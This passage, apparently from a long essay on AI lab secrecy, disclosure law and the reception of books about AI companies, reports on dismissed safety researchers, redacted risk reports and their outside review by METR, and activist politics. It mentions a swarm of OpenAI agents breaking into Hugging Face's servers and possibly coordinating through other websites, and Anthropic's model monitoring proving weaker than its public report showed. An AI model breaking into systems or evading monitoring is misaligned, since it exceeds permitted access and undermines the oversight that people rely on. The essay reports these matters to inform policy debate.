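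The three dismissed researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but gave him no more details. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts and reports that the researchers fear OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged others from disagreeing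 openly.

Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher can break a written rule while sincerely believing he is doing his job, especially if the rule is strict and the job is to inform outsiders. Deciding who is right would require knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what the policy allowed. It would also help to know whether OpenAI treats employees as severely when they share similar material with a customer or an investor. OpenAI hasn't published any of this, and the researchers may not be free to.

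In 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over what it called a leak. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had sent outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed, and that an earlier memo to the board about weak security had already annoyed management. In both cases, OpenAI punished researchers for sharing material with outsiders, though the researchers say they had removed sensitive details first. OpenAI may have been right both times, but employees now have reason to tell evaluators less than they need to know when the questions are awkward.

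### What the public versions leave out

Labs also remove parts of their reports on how dangerous their models are before publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says this is because some details would help malicious people and others, such as information about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. So Anthropic shows the fuller evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Since October it has given a team from METR access close to an employee's.

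Two of METR's reviews compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote for internal use. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the company's August report, which argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

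This is the most worrying case of secrecy in this area, because leaving out the examples made the account more favourable to the company. Some of them might have shown people how to evade the monitoring, which would be a good reason to withhold them. But Anthropic could have said in general terms that the monitoring had worse failures than the ones it described. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing from the review, although it had the right to veto or censor it.

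Anthropic also disclosed less publicly than privately about how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August the company told the public that AI had made this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to two.

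The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of the speed-up, though he granted that they made the work harder to check. The evidence also left a lot of room for judgement. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Readers who can't see the evidence can't form their own view of that range, and METR conceded that they had to trust its judgement more than it would like.

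Outside review has improved some of the published reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, and expected the company to publish an amended version. In a pilot study earlier in the year, METR examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the public text leaves out no important evidence, apart from exceptions it points out.

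Anthropic also publishes embarrassing information about itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits it with disclosing much that it could have hidden, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. We know about many of Anthropic's failures because it reported them, so a company that published nothing would appear to have fewer.

OpenAI has faced more pressure over what it left out. After it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and other security incidents, Representative Greg Casar asked it for step-by-step logs of what the agents had done. OpenAI pointed him to a presentation it had given at a security conference, a response that the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called "insufficient". A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate,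 and why it had not disclosed this. Researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website had suggested that the company knew about that case by June. Disclosing when a company learned of an incident would not teach an attacker anything, although releasing raw logs could.

### What the law now requires

California, New York and the European Union have each turned some voluntary disclosures into duties.

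| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Safety plans | Large labs publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Large labs publish a safety framework | Labs document the risks of the most powerful models for regulators |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to regulators without undue delay |
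| Training data | A short public summary, under a separate law | No such duty | A public summary that follows an official template |
| Staff who report problems | Protection for safety staff who go to officials or to managers | Protection under general labour law | Protection for workers who report breaches, and sometimes for going public |

California's safety law, SB 53, lets a company black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but the company must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, except that under SB 53 the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret unless the state challenges it.

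California's SB 53 also makes companies liable for breaking their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million, which gives them a reason to promise less. In an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal purposes, with no binding commitments about how it uses models internally. Amodei answers that the company needs flexibility, and that it argued for a stronger version of the law than the one California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky.

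SB 53 would help someone in Korbak's position only a little. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and it forbids contracts that would stop them. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. European law goes further and protects workers who go public if official channels fail to act or the danger is imminent. Neither law protects a general opinion that the company is reckless, which is the kind of criticism OpenAI's exit agreements had suppressed.

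In the European template for training data, a lab lists the main collections and the web domains from which it copied most. It doesn't have to list individual titles, so a novelist still couldn't use the template to find out whether a model was trained on her book.

### Which secrets prevent misuse

The labs' best argument for secrecy is still the danger of publishing weights. GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but that is little evidence about the risks of models that can break into companies' computer systems. The argument also applies to some details about data and safeguards. For example, a list of the virology papers that a lab removed from its training data would help someone planning an attack find useful research.

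The case for secrecy doesn't cover most of what the transparency index measures. The thirteen companies disclose almost nothing about the environmental and social effects of their models. No attacker needs to know how much electricity a training run used, the water use that a Uruguayan researcher had to sue to discover, or whether a departing employee could lose her shares. IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business, although it isn't racing to build the most capable model and has fewer methods that rivals would want to copy.

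Labs have a reason to keep their training methods secret, but only for a time, because publishing them could help careless labs. If open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months, competitors would learn little from a two-year-old method. Labs could publish their methods after a fixed delay, with exceptions decided by an outsider who holds no shares in the company. Anthropic already says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

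### What secrecy does to the books

Hao did much of her reporting while OpenAI's exit agreements were still in force, so some of the people best placed to criticise the company risked losing a lot of money by talking to her. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Andy Masley caught Hao's error about Chilean water by comparing her number with public figures. If she had made a similar mistake about the compute used for GPT-4, only OpenAI could have corrected her, and it would have had to publish the number to do so.

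Leaks also affect what the books cover. An employee can describe a quarrel from memory or forward an angry message, but few people can explain a whole training run, and anyone who copied the data would be easy to catch. Lawsuits produce a different kind of evidence. The ruling against Anthropic lists which pirate libraries it used, when, and how many books it took from each, while books about OpenAI mostly had to rely on its executives' opinions of each other.

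## How AI safety and policy readers received the books

Many of the insiders who have objected to secrecy at the labs, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Tomek Korbak, are safety researchers. Karen Hao thinks the fear of catastrophe that many such researchers share has still helped the companies. Her critics in the AI safety community reply that she has mistaken people who want to stop the companies for people who promote them.

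### Boomers, doomers and a shared belief

Hao thinks that boomers, who expect utopia from AGI, and doomers, who expect catastrophe, share one belief and each want to control the technology. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she supports this partly with something Altman wrote in 2013, two years before he helped found OpenAI. He quoted the saying that "the most successful people build religions" and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. OpenAI could not match Google's money or head start, so in Hao's account Altman offered researchers a mission instead. Boomers and doomers at OpenAI later each told her that Altman was one of them.

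Keach Hagey connects the same fears to the money behind the labs. Her Wall Street Journal extract opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Thiel had been an early funder of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the idea that AI could kill everyone, and had also invested in DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. OpenAI and later Anthropic each set out to be safer than the lab before it, which Mallaby called "a competitive safety thing".

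So fear of AI did help the labs recruit people and raise money. Some safety researchers find this as troubling as Hao does. Daniel Filan of METR, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

People often build things that frighten them, though, so the founders' history doesn't show that their fear was false or insincere. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby quotes a conversation in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he did research that he expected governments to use to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

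### Whether warnings of extinction help the companies

Hao's main political example is Altman's first testimony to the US Senate, in May 2023. She says senators asked him about jobs, copyright and the environment, and he pointed them to rogue systems that did not exist yet. Her paraphrase is a little unfair, because Altman also talked about job losses that day and proposed licences for powerful models, though the licences would have applied mostly to models that nobody had built.

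When Altman testified again in May 2025, he made a different argument, asking for a "light-touch" approach and saying that fifty sets of state rules would make it harder to beat China. Within weeks the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though the Senate later removed the ban. Hao told Democracy Now! that the timing was no coincidence, but said she had not reported on how the provision got into the bill. If Altman's testimony helped, it did so without mentioning extinction. He seems to use whichever argument suits the moment, which is a good reason to distrust him, but the episode also suggests that the companies can fend off regulation without frightening anyone.

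In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar charge about Europe. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. He points out that the European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Kayser-Bril says she pushed a few months later to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. In his view, the warnings made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the labs look like the only people who could handle the danger.

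The dates don't fit this story well. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with its rules on hiring and credit decisions. The Commission's main attempt to delay those rules came in late 2025, and it gave competitiveness as its reason. Kayser-Bril also complains that no executive who signed an earlier letter calling for a pause in training large models kept to it. Musk did sign that letter and then started an AI company, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it.

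Other critics think the warnings work as advertising. Quanta Magazine (2026) discusses a famous story from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped the model. Parmy Olson, who was fairly kind about the founders' motives in *Supremacy*, now writes that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch" (Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*). She says talk of extinction has gone out of fashion and that Altman and his peers now warn about lost jobs instead. The job warnings could easily help sales, because an employer who hears that AI will replace office workers may want to buy it before a competitor does.

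The frightening events of 2026 are harder to explain as advertising. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, OpenAI had to pause some of its work and answer questions from Congress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains many of the warnings more simply, by noting that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them. People outside the labs then hear a company describe a danger they can't see while it spends hundreds of billions of dollars making AI more powerful, and they suspect hypocrisy or marketing.

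Most leaders in the rest of the industry have played down fears about AI, which counts against the idea that fear is generally good for business. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained most from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophes. Their opposition counts against the idea that they wanted strict safety laws to keep out smaller competitors. It doesn't rule out Hao's suspicion that they like to discuss distant dangers as long as nobody passes laws to address those dangers.

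OpenAI's publicity staff seem to have found warnings more embarrassing than useful. A former researcher there told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

Altman's own record is the best evidence for the cynical reading. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had plenty of investors and customers, he was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct. Warnings can attract idealistic researchers to a small laboratory and regulators to a large company, so a calculating executive would change his emphasis this way, but so would someone who had become more optimistic. The usefulness of a warning to Altman can't settle whether it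 is true. Burglar alarm firms profit from the fear of burglary, and burglary is real, though alarm firms, unlike AI companies, don't usually produce the thing they warn about.

### A warning from people who sell no AI

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a good test of Hao's argument because its authors want nobody, including themselves, to build superintelligence, and they call for an international ban. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that sells no models. They argue that engineers can't choose exactly what an AI will end up wanting, that a system much smarter than people would probably want something strange, and that keeping people alive would not be the most efficient way to get it.

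The companies can't have invented this argument. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, traces most of it to blogs and mailing lists from 2005 to 2008, before any of the leading labs existed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, calling the idea that extinction is "some sort of corporate PR stunt" demonstrably false, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are scared of what they are building and would like somebody to defuse the race, though they don't believe anyone can.

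The argument's age is also a weakness, since its authors developed it before anyone had seen a large language model. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but isn't. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and plainly do not regard the book as free advertising, since they begin by saying that their critics tell them their work "will destroy the world".

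Yudkowsky still fits part of Hao's description. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a related book about Silicon Valley's hopes for the future that begins with Yudkowsky. His ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality, so he shares the boomers' belief that the right kind of machine could bring something close to paradise. He also helped the people he was trying to warn, according to Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

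Hao is therefore right that boomers and doomers share a premise, and that warnings have sometimes led to more building. But people can agree that a technology could be built and still disagree about whether to build it. She is wrong to say that doomers conclude they must control the technology themselves. That describes Anthropic's founders fairly well, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, or the protesters who want the labs to stop.

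### How safety readers used Hagey, Mallaby and Lovely

Zvi Mowshowitz had argued since 2023 that Altman deserved to lose his job for misleading the board, and that Altman's allies had made up the story of a coup by safety people. He thought Hagey's extract confirmed both points. He mainly objected that she opened with Thiel's warning, because a reader who stopped early would believe the coup story, which the rest of the extract refutes. Mowshowitz thinks such stories mattered only because they made Altman suspicious enough to try to remove Helen Toner from the board.

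His reading conflicts with that of Hao, who told Democracy Now! that the board leaned towards the doomers and could no longer tell which side Altman was on. Mowshowitz has a stake in this, since the coup story blames people who share his fears. He also pasted the article into Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and reported that its answer also called the dismissal justified. One of his readers replied that a question like that would probably get a yes whatever the article said. But later testimony, including Toner's, has mostly supported his account of why the directors acted.

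The LessWrong reviewer of *The Infinity Machine* read Mallaby mainly to find out whether DeepMind's leaders were the right people to handle superintelligence. Mallaby says Hassabis wants to be a pure scientist and also identifies with the hero of *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a boy the military trains to save humanity. The reviewer thinks trying to be both is a mistake, because saving humanity is a full-time job. Hassabis's preference for science may also have lost DeepMind its lead. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and the reviewer says DeepMind fell behind around 2019 because it underestimated what scaling could do.

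After reading the book, the reviewer thinks much better of Mustafa Suleyman but doubts that he has the political skill for the job he wants. The reviewer also corrects Mallaby for confusing two institutes that study catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention his neglect of data workers. A reader who worries mainly about extinction can call the book "a very good history of DeepMind" without noticing that omission.

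When Garrison Lovely promoted *Obsolete* to effective altruists, he said he had written it to bring people up to date, "especially skeptics and lefties", and to teach something to those already working on AI. He had interviewed both Yudkowsky and Deborah Raji, whose research is closer to the AI ethics community. He warned his readers that the book was not orthodox AI safety rewritten for the public, and asked them to criticise it openly. He hoped it would do for AI what Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism, though Carson had the advantage that her readers could already find dead birds on their lawns.

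### Andy Masley and the charge of partisanship

Masley's correction of Hao's water figure tested, in a small way, whether the two camps could trust each other's facts. His links to effective altruism, mentioned in WIRED's (2025) report, gave suspicious readers a reason to see the correction as an attack by the other side. Masley says people he met at parties were already calling him a "tech bro" for defending chatbots' energy use.

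Masley's affiliation might explain why he chose to check Hao's book rather than one by an AI enthusiast, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone could repeat. Neither he nor Hao treated the exchange as a fight between camps for long, and he praised her for being "super direct".

Some of Masley's admirers criticised Hao more harshly than he did. In July 2026 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, interviewed him for a podcast (Bateman and Masley (2026), in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*). Bateman suggested that a popular story about wicked data centres had led Hao into "lazy mistakes". That is unfair, because she and her collaborator had tried to check the figure. Masley himself said that he did not know how data centres affected many other countries, that he was not hostile to the rest of Hao's work, and that he worried the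 labs behaved "as if they have imperial ambitions".

Tibor Dessewffy, writing for a European centre for digital policy, also accepted Hao's concern but not all of her conclusions. He finds the present course of AI worrying but thinks its future form is "anything but certain". Policy readers like Bateman and Dessewffy have mostly treated *Empire of AI* as a source of evidence and proposals to check one at a time, which lets them reject its theory of empire while keeping its reporting.

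### What the books changed in policy

In June 2025, a month after Hao's and Hagey's books came out, two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* online. It brought together court papers, company documents and press reports about OpenAI's governance, its culture and the honesty of its leaders, along with proposals for reform. The collection made scattered accusations much easier to find but did not strengthen the evidence for them. Because the groups drew on Hao's and Hagey's reporting, a story that appears in both Hao's book and *The OpenAI Files* may have only one source.

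The books had less influence on the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain published its open letter in April 2025, and on 5 May OpenAI said that its nonprofit would keep control, two weeks before either book went on sale. Campaigners could have used an extract from Hagey's book that appeared in March, but Delaware's attorney general had started looking into the plan in 2024. OpenAI took its critics seriously. The Midas Project's founder said later in 2025 that the company had subpoenaed the group as part of its court fight with Musk and wanted to know who funded the group.

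Lawyers in that case used Hagey's work more directly, questioning Ilya Sutskever under oath about two of her sentences. Such influence is easy to document. Similar proof that the books influenced legislation would be a bill or hearing record that cited one of them, or a politician who said that reading one had changed her mind.

Hao deserves only part of the credit for opposition to data centres. Some people did get their views from her. Masley told Bateman that when he asked people why they worried about data centres in poorer countries, they usually named *Empire of AI*. But Fortune (2026) puts the turning point in American opposition at around February 2026, nine months after the book came out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. People whose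 electricity bills have gone up can object to a nearby data centre without relying on Hao's argument about empire.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more likely to have influenced a politician. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. By September he had proposed a ban on superintelligence, close to the one their book asks for, and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The order of events suggests that they persuaded him, though he had been attacking the power of billionaires for decades and may have been easy to persuade.

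### Alliance and rupture in 2026

Sanders's interest gave the safety community an ally on the left. It also annoyed some of the community's longest-standing critics there, including Bender and Hanna, who had mocked his panel on existential threat in May.

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join forces with people angry at the AI companies for other reasons. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw crowds, but that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would not. He thinks both groups face the same unaccountable billionaires. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad coalition would drop existential risk as soon as it had to compromise on a bill. He would rather rely on the experts' credibility and on the mild support for regulation that most people already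 express.

Polling and protest turnout support McCoy's view. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, every group of the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. But Leicht's fear is also reasonable, because a ban on new data centres in one county would please local residents without stopping a lab from training the same model in the next county.

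Anger at the companies has also become dangerous. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and posted in a forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people with no connection to AI safety cheered it on social media. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June, uses the term "AI populists" for people who see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power. She expects them to keep expressing their anger until they feel they will share in what AI produces.

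The March protest at Anthropic's office would have been odd a few years earlier, when many safety advocates regarded the company as their lab. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team there, resigned in February. After Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the essay implied Anthropic had the technical problem of controlling AI "covered", which he did not think was true. Hao similarly argues that a company claiming to fear the technology can use that fear to argue that it should be the one to build it.

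The break is far from complete. Safety researchers still take jobs at Anthropic, and the field is small enough that they often share friends, houses and funders with the people who assess the company. Transformer, which has criticised the labs for turning warnings to their own advantage, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism that has put more than $205 million into preparing for advanced AI since January 2024. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, accuses respected safety researchers of selling out by working for the labs. She also says Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky have let the cause down, although Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is speeding up the race and Yudkowsky wants to ban what it is trying to build.
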